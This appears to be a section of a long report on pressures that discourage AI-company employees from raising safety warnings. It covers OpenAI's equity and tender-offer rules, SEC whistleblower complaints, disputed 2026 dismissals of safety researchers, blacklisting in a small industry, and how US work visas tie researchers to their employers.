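Later that month OpenAI changed its rules on share sales. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and that former employees working for competitors could sell on the same terms as other former employees. OpenAI also gave up the power to force a buyout at fair market value and promised to rewrite its documents accordingly. Current staff would still get priority if people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

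Piper had asked for a commitment not to exclude anyone from a sale for criticising OpenAI or refusing to sign a document. The June changes, as CNBC described them, did not include one. The closest was a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had offered all "eligible" current and former employees the chance to sell at the same price, regardless of what they signed on leaving, and did not expect that to change. Someone worried about retaliation would want to know who decides eligibility.

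### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing the exit agreement, believing at the time that he would lose his equity as a result. He described the decision on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, after a user, simeon_c, suggested raising money to compensate him. Kokotajlo found the equity hard to value but estimated that it was about 85% of his family's net worth. When asked, he confirmed that giving it up would leave the family with the other 15%.

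He was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth so that he could criticise OpenAI later. He was not holding back a particular revelation, was not yet sure what he would say, and admitted to being "a bit scared of media attention". Refusing left him free to give his opinion of the company and discuss facts that were already public, but he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

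In its message of 23 May, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units, even for people who had not signed. On those terms he should have kept his units, but he could not have known that when he refused to sign.

Counting every signature on the exit agreement as a suppressed warning would overstate the damage. Departing employees who had no complaint gave up very little by promising not to complain, and many must have assumed that the papers were routine. A better measure would be how many people spoke up after OpenAI released them from the agreement. Some former employees signed an open letter on the right to warn in June 2024. But by then the dispute over the exit papers had given staff a new grievance and a large audience, so the timing does not show that the release led them to sign.

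The exit papers are still the clearest evidence that a frontier AI company has used equity to control what people say. The agreement explicitly made equity conditional on silence, whereas a vesting date discourages warnings only as a side effect.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

The exit papers covered criticism of OpenAI in general. Another dispute concerned reports to the government, which the law protects much more strongly. In June 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, and followed up on 1 July with a letter to its chair, Gary Gensler.

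Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*. The agreements also allegedly made employees waive their right to whistleblower compensation. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* reports that the whistleblowers wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.

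The SEC pays rewards to people whose information leads to large penalties, and these rewards are among the few payments that could make up for lost shares. An employee who had waived this compensation would still have risked losing equity, but with less chance of making up the loss.

Having to ask for consent might deter employees from reporting even if the company always gave it, because asking would reveal their plans to their employer. Senator Chuck Grassley's office received a copy of the whistleblowers' letter, and Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had let them. A truthful count would be rare evidence of how many employees wanted to report something, although it would leave out those who were afraid to ask.

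The allegations remain unproven. The letter sometimes called the agreements "prior NDAs", and Law360 could not immediately tell whether they were still in force. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements since then.

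### Who has been able to sell

The share sale that ended in March 2024, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, had already shown that employees could not count on the timing of sales. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) notes that the company had originally planned the sale for 2023. It was still pending in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman.

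The first large test of the new rules came in December 2024, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share. About 400 current and former employees could take part (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*). Sellers had to have received their stock more than two years earlier, and none could sell more than $10 million.

OpenAI put the total that people were eligible to sell at $2 billion, an average of about $5 million each. If everyone had wanted to sell everything they could, $400 million of stock would have had no buyer. Former employees would have borne that shortfall, because OpenAI guaranteed current staff the full $10 million but former staff only $2 million. The equal limit announced in June therefore applied only if there was enough money to buy all the shares offered.

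A researcher with $10 million in eligible stock might have been thinking of resigning in protest that November. Staying until Christmas guaranteed the sale of all of it, while resigning earlier put up to $8 million of the sale in doubt. The researcher would still have owned any unsold shares and might have sold them in a later round. But waiting a few weeks could be worth a lot of money, as it is before a large vesting date.

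Employees have since been able to sell much more. Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* records a later tender of $6.6 billion, and Newsquawk's *OpenAI reportedly buys back USD 7bln of employee shares* puts the company's reported August 2026 buyback at $7 billion. Each sale should weaken the company's hold over participants, because a former employee who has already received $10 million can afford to miss the next one.

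Threatening to exclude employees from a share sale has little force if they do not plan to sell, and Anthropic's experience suggests that some do not want to sell at all. The company completed its second tender offer in April 2026 at a reported valuation of $350 billion. Augment reports that staff offered to sell less than investors were willing to buy, because employees preferred to keep their shares. That choice was profitable, since at November's offer price of $83 Anthropic's 13.4 billion outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, roughly three times the April valuation. Each share rose by somewhat less than that because the company had issued new ones in the meantime.

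They may have held on because a listing was only months away. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI had no listing in sight, and an employee who missed a tender offer did not know when the next chance to sell would come.

Even giving equity away could require the company's help. In 2024, OpenAI ran "donation rounds" that let current employees give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit, but former employees could be left out. This would have mattered to staff who had taken the job partly to donate their earnings. OpenAI later opened donations to former staff, according to FeedBagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

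### What a stock market listing changes

Once a company's shares trade on an exchange, shareholders no longer need the company to find them a buyer. But they usually have to wait, because insiders agree not to sell for a period after the listing, called a lock-up. Model prospectus wording published by the law firm Cooley sets the lock-up at 180 days and covers directors, executives and the holders of nearly all the stock.

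Anthropic considered a longer period, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, before choosing a staggered one. According to MarketWatch's summary, the prospectus allows the following releases.

| Date | Shares that may become available for sale |
|---|---|
| First day of trading, November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff and by directors and officers other than the founders |
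| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

Further releases follow roughly every two weeks after each earnings report until all the shares are released. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that holders could get from options, restricted stock units and convertible notes. The releases up to February also have caps and other conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

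A lock-up can delay a sale as long as missing a tender offer can, but it gives the company much less power over individuals. Anthropic published its lock-up schedule in advance, and the first release includes both current and former employees, so a researcher who has publicly attacked the company can sell on the same day as one who has praised it. The standard wording usually leaves some discretion by allowing earlier sales with written consent. This could be used to let a favored person sell early, but hardly to keep a critic waiting past the published date.

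When a company goes public, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on retaliation, which applies mainly to public companies, also covers its employees. But few warnings about dangerous models would qualify for this protection.

Listed companies also commonly let staff trade only during set periods, and the law forbids anyone to trade on important information that the public does not have. An employee who discovers a grave, undisclosed problem with a model may therefore have to keep their shares until the company discloses it, by which time the price may have fallen. This gives the employee a financial reason to hope the problem is fixed quietly. That incentive does not depend on whether managers like the employee, and it would disappear if the company were open about the danger.

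OpenAI's staff still depend on tender offers to sell their shares, and the company's control over sales will matter for as long as it stays private. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing, but later that month the New York Times reported that it was considering a delay, according to Calcalist.

### A power that the company never uses

A private company's right to exclude people from tender offers may not discourage anyone from speaking if the company has never used it.

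The company could point out that such powers are ordinary. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over how they repurchase their equity. They need some control over who owns their shares, and lawyers drafting the terms naturally reserve more discretion than the company expects to use. On this view, employees have no reason to fear the clause if it has never harmed anyone.

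A company's record of never stopping a critic from selling shares is less reassuring than it looks, because the record would be the same if everyone were too frightened to criticise the company. Employees can take reassurance only from cases where a known critic tried to sell and succeeded.

The deterrent depends on how likely exclusion from share sales seems and how much it would cost. Suppose a former employee has $5 million in vested shares and sees a 5% chance that public criticism would lead the company to exclude them. If no listing is expected, they might value shares they cannot sell at half their nominal value, so the expected cost of speaking is 5% of $2.5 million, or $125,000. If a listing is six months away, exclusion might reduce the shares' value to them by only a tenth, and the expected cost falls to $25,000.

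These figures are invented, but they suggest the power would discourage some warnings much more than others. Someone who believes a model could kill thousands of people is unlikely to stay silent over $125,000, but a person with an early, uncertain worry about sloppy testing might well stay silent, since speaking would bring them no money and perhaps little thanks. Those early worries may be the most useful, because there is still time to act on them.

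How likely employees think they are to be excluded from share sales also depends on the company's past conduct. OpenAI threatened in writing to bar a former employee from selling, so its staff have more reason for suspicion than staff at a company that copied the same clause from a template and forgot about it. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell shares before their company goes public, told CNBC that treating former employees as opponents sends a message to current ones, who will eventually leave too.

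Some evidence suggests that the power has limited effect today. Jacob Coxon still held OpenAI equity, according to Mills, when he warned publicly in September 2026 that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Another former OpenAI researcher, Ho, told Fortune (2026) in July that his locked-up vested equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. He still spoke frankly about how hard it is for AI companies to make money. He also suspected that most of his former colleagues did not dwell on their equity, and if he is right, the power cannot deter them much. But both men had already chosen to talk to reporters, and anyone the power had silenced would not appear in such interviews.

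OpenAI's next tender offer could provide better evidence. If Coxon and other public critics can sell on the same terms as everyone else, holders who have kept quiet will have good reason to think speaking out is less risky than they had assumed. If the company excludes a critic without a convincing explanation, holders should consider it much riskier, even if they have never read the documents.

A company could remove the doubt without giving up control of its shares. It could choose the buyer, the date and the total size of each sale, but promise by contract to let every holder sell the same proportion of their shares. It would lose the ability to exclude someone who had, for example, stolen trade secrets, but it could take that person to court. Many private companies have the power to choose who can sell, so having it is weak evidence of bad intent. Refusing to give it up after employees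 have explained why it frightens them would be stronger evidence.

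## Dismissal and the fear of being shut out of a small industry

An employee who loses a job at one AI company would normally hope to find another at a competitor. Blacklisting, in which several employers refuse to hire someone because of what the person said about one of them, would remove that option.

More ordinary obstacles can look like being shut out of the industry. A bad reference is one former employer's opinion, which the next employer can weigh against others or ignore. A non-compete clause is a promise not to work for a competitor for a set time after leaving, and it binds everyone who signs it, whether or not they criticise the company. A reputation for disloyalty can come from something other than a warning, such as walking out in the middle of a project.

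Suppose a researcher tells a journalist that their employer skipped a safety test, and four other companies then turn the researcher down because they do not want staff who talk to journalists about their employers. That is blacklisting, even if the four companies never discussed it. It differs from a bad reference, where the old manager tells another company that the researcher was difficult to work with. The researcher would probably never find out about the blacklisting, because companies seldom explain why they reject an applicant, so the fear of it is hard to confirm or dispel.

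### Few employers, and work that needs their models

The risk of being shut out depends heavily on the number of possible employers. Suppose that each company that would otherwise have hired the researcher has a 50% chance of refusing because of the warning. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is about one in a million with 20 companies, about 3% with five, and 12.5% with three. But if they all hear the same rumour or call the same former manager, they will tend to refuse together, and the chance that all of them refuse could approach 50% however many there are.

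Frontier AI has few employers because the work needs enormous amounts of computing power. Fortune (2026) noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were building their own data centres as well as buying capacity from cloud providers, and that newer, smaller AI companies might struggle to get the chips they needed.

Some safety research can also only be done inside the company that builds the model. Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe such work in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they published after OpenAI dismissed them in 2026. Tomek Korbak had been investigating why the written reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become less useful for monitoring them. An outsider could hardly do that without access to the models and their training records. Someone with this specialism could easily find well-paid work elsewhere in software, but would have to give up the research.

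Researchers in most fields prove their ability by publishing. If a researcher's best work is confidential, a new employer has to rely more on what former managers and colleagues say about them. Fortune (2024) reported that when Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024, he complained that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research.

Shared investors could make it harder for a critic to find another job in the industry. Microsoft, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor in two companies can lose money if a critic damages either one, which gives it a possible motive to quietly advise one company against hiring the other's critic. No case of an investor doing so has come to light.

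### Why a rival might hire a critic

Blacklisting works only if companies turn away critics they would otherwise want to hire. Each company would do best if the others refused to hire critics and it could choose freely among them.

AI companies compete so hard for staff that leaving one on bad terms may not matter much. In January 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced that her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, had parted ways with Barret Zoph. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hired Zoph and two colleagues, a move that an OpenAI executive said had been in the works for several weeks. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) called the departures abrupt and "seemingly acrimonious". But the quarrel was not over a safety warning, and companies may be more willing to hire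 someone who quarrelled with an employer than someone who publicly accused one.

Hiring someone who has warned about a competitor brings a company expertise and makes it look more careful than the competitor. The second benefit disappears if the warning applies to the whole industry. Anthropic might be glad to hire a researcher who thinks OpenAI's tests are sloppy, but it has less reason to hire one who says, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, that neither company is acting responsibly. A person who has taken internal documents to a regulator might worry every employer, because they could do the same at their next job.

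If this is right, people whose complaint is about one company have the least reason to fear blacklisting, and people who think nobody should be building these systems at the present speed have the most. But the second group may also be the least interested in another job building them at that speed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff. All three were well connected in the field. Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

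Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in.

The three describe different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his written account, in which he says "Talking to METR was my job" and describes a security guard taking his badge and walking him out.

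Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and he denies ever sharing any.

Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared among her own in her inbox, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

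They regard these reasons as pretexts. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues argue that they followed the company's rules and norms as they stood at the time. They point out that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that people cannot monitor. They write that he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

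They also deny being the source of an article in The Information about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The article had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques, so they had no reason to leak the technique. They had also heard rumours about a memo to the board that someone had shared, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI rejects this account. On 9 October, it called the matter a breach of trust and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising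 concerns."

The memo praised the three researchers' work. OpenAI agreed with their letter's recommendations to give outside safety auditors a place within the company, keep its models monitorable, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it believes the fired safety researchers mishandled. When TechCrunch asked which policies they had violated, it got no direct answer, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The reasons may be innocent, since employers are often vague about dismissals to protect people's privacy or avoid a lawsuit, and describing a secret in detail might reveal it. But the vagueness prevents outsiders from checking the accusation.

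### What came out later

Later in October, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI had let researchers from Redwood and METR examine its internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI reportedly checked the three employees' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically.

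Someone leaking secrets might use disappearing messages, but so might anyone careful about privacy, including many people who work on security. The setting also deleted the messages that could have shown whether the researchers had leaked secrets.

OpenAI had other reasons to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. This makes it more believable that the company was reacting to a security problem and would have dismissed even people who had never mentioned safety. A company worried about security might also punish a minor lapse that it would have overlooked a few months earlier. The three allege roughly this when they write that "conduct that was considered normal last month" had become grounds for dismissal.

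On 29 October, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman, calling the three dismissed researchers "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They set a deadline of 13 November.

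The lawmakers' letter also cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If this account is right, the two employees were willing to speak up, and their warning failed because executives did not act on it. Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished them, so the episode is a poor example of retaliation, but colleagues who heard about it may have concluded that warning a manager was a waste of time.

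### Breach of policy or pretext

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and gave the handling of information as its reason. They also agree that Korbak and Balesni had talked a great deal to people outside the company, and that Wang had opened an email not meant for her. They disagree about whether any of the three shared something they should not have, and whether that was why OpenAI dismissed them. Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review that had tested either account.

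The strongest point in OpenAI's favour is that many employees had spoken up without losing their jobs. In July, over a thousand staff from the leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, and 394 of them worked at OpenAI. If the company were dismissing people for expressing concern in public, it would probably have dismissed far more than three. It could have made an example of the most prominent critics, but Korbak and Balesni were mainly known for technical research and work with outside groups.

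The researchers' case is stronger on the details. They say that OpenAI gave them different reasons and that Korbak received nothing in writing. Accidentally opening an email has little to do with how someone talks to METR, so it is odd that the company discovered both offences at the same time, in people who had worked together before joining it. The Signal chats might explain this, as an offence common to all three, but then it is puzzling that Wang thought the email was the reason. All three had also posted in September calling for a slower pace or highlighting safety concerns.

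Both explanations could be true. The researchers might have broken a rule, and OpenAI might have enforced it more harshly because they had become inconvenient. The best test would be how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules. If a product manager had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside contact and received only a reprimand, the claim of a pretext would be much more convincing. Dismissals of several such employees who had never spoken about safety would instead make OpenAI's account much more convincing. OpenAI's personnel records should show how it handled these cases, but an outside investigator would need access to them.

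### The effect on colleagues

The dismissals could have a chilling effect even if OpenAI has described them accurately, because the effect depends on what colleagues believe. Korbak and colleagues write that people they used to work with have become afraid to speak, and to work in ways that used to be "an integral part of working at OpenAI". Wang said that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

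The people making these claims have a grievance against the company, but they are also well placed to know how their friends there feel. The complaint predates the dismissals, so some of the caution at OpenAI in October 2026 may have been there already. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, described a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks. He told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

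When rules are unclear, a dismissal can frighten more people than the company intends. Employees who don't know exactly what they may tell METR have to share much less than the rules allow. They might ask a lawyer before sending an ordinary test result, or decide not to send it, and whistleblower law would not protect them if they guessed wrong. Presumably OpenAI wants its staff to be afraid of leaking secrets, but the same fear does harm when it stops them from sharing information that the company wants evaluators to have.

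The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If staff are mainly afraid of breaking a rule by accident, clear written rules should bring back most conversations with these organisations, even if the company never reconsiders the dismissals. The rules will make little difference if staff are afraid of being seen as critics. METR and similar groups could detect any change by tracking how often OpenAI employees contact them and how candid those employees are. They would have to allow for the Hugging Face investigation, which must have made contact unusually frequent in the summer.

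The publicity also affects the fear of blacklisting. When a famous company announces that it dismissed someone for a breach of trust, the announcement acts as a bad reference to every employer in the industry, though it can also attract employers who sympathise. If another frontier company hires one of the three, their former colleagues should worry less about being shut out. If only nonprofits and universities hire them, the result will be harder to interpret, because the three may prefer to work there.

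### Earlier disputed dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 led to a similar dispute. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarised the account Aschenbrenner gave on a podcast. Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the letter in which OpenAI staff demanded that the board resign, and had written a memo of his own views. Thezvi thought the story reflected badly on OpenAI if it was true and complete, but cautioned that it was only one side. OpenAI had not responded more than a week later.

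If Aschenbrenner is right that refusing to sign the letter counted against him, the episode suggests that an employee can get into trouble at OpenAI for not joining colleagues in supporting the management, though refusing to sign is not itself a warning. The three researchers dismissed in 2026 were less isolated, since hundreds of their colleagues had signed the petition for a slower pace.

Another dispute followed in February 2026. OpenAI dismissed a top safety executive after she had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the radio station KFGO. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

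In each of these disputes, an employee who had disagreed with the company lost their job and gave an explanation that OpenAI either contested or did not answer. OpenAI may be finding excuses to remove its critics, but the same pattern would appear in the news even if it dismissed critics no more often than other employees, because journalists are much more likely to write about a dismissal when the employee had recently objected to something. To tell the difference, one would need to know how many employees OpenAI dismisses in a year and how many of them had raised concerns.

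### What became of people who left

Jan Leike is the clearest example of someone who criticised an AI company and was not blacklisted. He led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, until he resigned in May 2024 and publicly complained that safety had taken a back seat to products. Anthropic hired him the same month. But he had criticised one of Anthropic's competitors and was one of the best-known researchers in his specialism, so he was at much less risk of blacklisting than most employees.

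Others who gave no public warning have moved just as easily. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and joined Thinking Machines Lab the following February. Lilian Weng, who had led safety at OpenAI, also went to Thinking Machines Lab. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's safety research on mental health, left for Anthropic around the start of 2026. According to Brandom, she was one of several alignment researchers Anthropic had drawn away from OpenAI. These moves show that safety staff are in demand, but they are weak evidence of what happens to critics.

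Some people who left have founded their own organisations. Former OpenAI safety staff who disagreed with the company started Anthropic with funding from investors. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI. When Brundage resigned, he said he planned to start or join a nonprofit working on AI policy, partly because people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype "when they come from industry".

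Brundage's explanation makes it harder to infer blacklisting from people's careers. If critics rarely return to frontier companies, the companies may be refusing to hire them, but the critics may also think they are more believable outside, or may not want to work for a company they think is endangering the world.

Former employees at least seem able to go on criticising. According to Fortune, in 2025 Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry took part in a court filing that accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots, and then signed an open letter about the same issue. Their willingness to oppose the company publicly well after leaving it might mean that they had suffered little for speaking out, or that they had already lost whatever they were going to lose.

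All of these people are well known, so the record probably looks better than it is. A famous researcher can get a job because of their fame. A junior engineer who complained, lost their job and couldn't find another would probably not appear in the news, and reporters would soon stop quoting someone who left the field for good. It can also be hard to tell who resigned and who was forced out. When Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left Elon Musk's AI company in February 2026, they posted friendly farewells, but Musk made it sound as though he had forced them out (Tech Brew, 2026).

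Gizmodo has remarked on the high turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders, and so many departures make a fairer study possible. A researcher could list everyone who left the frontier companies' safety teams in a given year, including little-known people, and compare how long critics and non-critics of similar seniority took to find their next job and whether that job gave them access to frontier models. The July open letter would provide a much larger group, at least among signatories who gave their names. But signing alongside a thousand colleagues is a mild form of criticism, so a finding that it did no harm would not reassure someone thinking of speaking alone.

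Such a study should measure delays as well as outright exclusion. Critics might all find work eventually but take three months longer than other people, because a few employers hesitate or want to make more calls. A wealthy citizen could easily wait that long, but an employee on a work visa, who generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor, might have to leave the country before the offer came.

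## Visas tied to the employer

The H-1B is the main US temporary visa for skilled workers. An employer sponsors a particular person for a particular job, and the right to stay depends on having a sponsor. Federal law generally allows 65,000 new H-1B visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American institutions, according to *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked* (Ramesh, 2026). Demand exceeds this limit, so the government runs a lottery. A first visa lasts up to three years, and the employer can usually extend it to a total of six.

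A citizen fired for giving a warning loses pay and unvested shares. An H-1B holder may also have to leave the country, often with a spouse and children, and may lose years of progress towards a green card. These immigration consequences can follow even if nobody at the company wants them.

### The 60 days after a dismissal

An H-1B holder who loses a job may stay in the United States for up to 60 days, or until the approved visa period ends if that comes sooner. A letter from the US Chamber of Commerce, *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026), notes that a worker can use this grace period only once in each approved visa period and cannot work during it, and that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can shorten or refuse it in individual cases.

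The 60-day grace period runs from the last day of work, not the final pay date, according to Outlook Business (2026), so severance pay does not extend it. When Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, it offered those laid off at least 16 weeks of base pay, nearly twice the length of the grace period. A company can give visa holders more time by giving them several weeks' notice, but it is unlikely to do this for someone it has just accused of a breach of trust. If a security guard walked a visa holder out of the building, as happened to Tomek Korbak at OpenAI, the 60 days would run from that day.

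A new employer has to file a petition for the researcher before the time runs out. The Department of Labor must first certify the job's pay and conditions, which normally takes about a week. Under a rule called portability, the researcher can start work as soon as the employer files, without waiting for the government's decision. To leave time for the certification and paperwork, the researcher needs a firm offer by about day 45.

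Anyone without a sponsor by the deadline can apply to become a visitor and keep looking, unpaid. This is still legal, but Outlook Business reports that it is getting harder. Rajiv Khanna, an immigration lawyer, has seen more demands for extra evidence and more warnings of refusal than ever before. If researchers leave, a later employer can petition to bring them back, normally without the lottery, because the government has already counted them towards the annual limit.

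A husband or wife who came as a dependant holds an H-4 visa, which depends on the researcher's H-1B status. Some H-4 holders are allowed to work, mainly those whose partner is far enough along in applying for a green card, but they can lose that permission too, so one dismissal can end both incomes. A couple is safer if each partner has an H-1B, because one who loses a job can become the other's dependant, though this helps less if both work for the same AI company.

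Whistleblower law can rarely provide a remedy in time. Even a temporary order under SB 53 would help only if it put the researcher back in the job within about two months, and money awarded two years later would not undo a move to another continent.

### How a dismissal affects a green card application

Most people who get a green card through their job depend on the employer for several years. The company first advertises the job to show that no qualified American worker is available, then asks the Department of Labor for a certificate. This stage, known as PERM, commonly takes more than a year. The company then files an immigrant petition for the employee. Once the government approves it, the employee waits for one of a limited number of green cards to become available, then makes a final application.

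The cost of changing employer depends on how far this has got.

| Stage when the employee leaves | What the employee keeps | What a new employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Petition not yet approved | Nothing | Start from the beginning |
| Petition approved, waiting for a green card | Their place in the queue | Get a new certificate and petition |
| Final application pending for less than 180 days | Their place in the queue | Usually get a new certificate and petition |
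| Final application pending for 180 days or more | The whole application, if the new job is similar | Confirm the job offer |
| Green card granted | Everything | Nothing |

Leaving or losing a job sets a worker back most just before the government approves the employer's green card petition. A worker who loses the job a week before approval may have to start again after two years of paperwork, whereas after approval they would normally keep their place in the green card queue.

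The loss is worse near the end of the H-1B's six-year limit, because an approved petition is the usual way to stay longer. A researcher in the sixth year without one might find a new sponsor in a week and still have to leave a few months later, because the new employer could not complete a fresh application in time.

The company also decides when to start the process. If it waits two years, its staff spend longer in the most vulnerable stage, whether or not the company intends this.

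Outlook Business describes green card backlogs that last decades for Indian workers. Once their petition is approved, these workers can change employers and keep their place in the queue. The new employer must be willing to repeat the paperwork, which a wealthy AI company can easily afford.

Changing employers has recently become riskier, though. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from PERM. Those companies could still sponsor a dismissed researcher's H-1B, but they could not restart the usual green card process while the suspension lasts.

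People who have reached the final application often work on a separate permit and no longer need the H-1B. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that in December 2025 DHS cut the maximum length of work permits from five years to 18 months for certain categories of foreign nationals. Slow renewals have also left some people unable to work legally while they wait. A researcher near the end of the process may therefore be legally free to change employers but reluctant to do so when a permit is about to expire.

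Researchers can petition for their own green cards, without an employer's sponsorship, if they have extraordinary ability or their work is in the national interest. A well-published AI researcher has a reasonable chance of qualifying on either ground. The approval remains valid if the researcher is dismissed, but they still need another lawful way to stay until the green card arrives.

### Other visas

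The O-1 visa is also for people of extraordinary ability, and it suits researchers with a strong publication record. Unlike the H-1B, it has no lottery and no six-year limit. After a dismissal, an O-1 holder gets the same 60 days as an H-1B holder but cannot start a new job until the government approves the new employer's petition. A spouse on the dependent visa cannot work. O-1 holders are probably less afraid of dismissal on average because other companies want them, even though the visa itself is slightly less flexible than the H-1B.

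The L-1 visa lets a multinational company move staff from a foreign office to an American one, for example from Google DeepMind's London headquarters to California. It ties employees to their employer more tightly than the H-1B does, because an unrelated company cannot take over the sponsorship. A dismissed L-1 holder has to qualify for a different visa, and if that is an H-1B, they normally have to enter an annual lottery.

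Foreign graduates of American universities can usually work in their field for a year, or for three years if they studied science or engineering. This permission is not tied to one employer, and the rules have long allowed a total of 90 days without a job, or 150 with the science extension. But most of these graduates will need an H-1B before long, and only an employer can enter them in the lottery. A junior engineer who loses a job shortly before the spring registration may miss that year's lottery.

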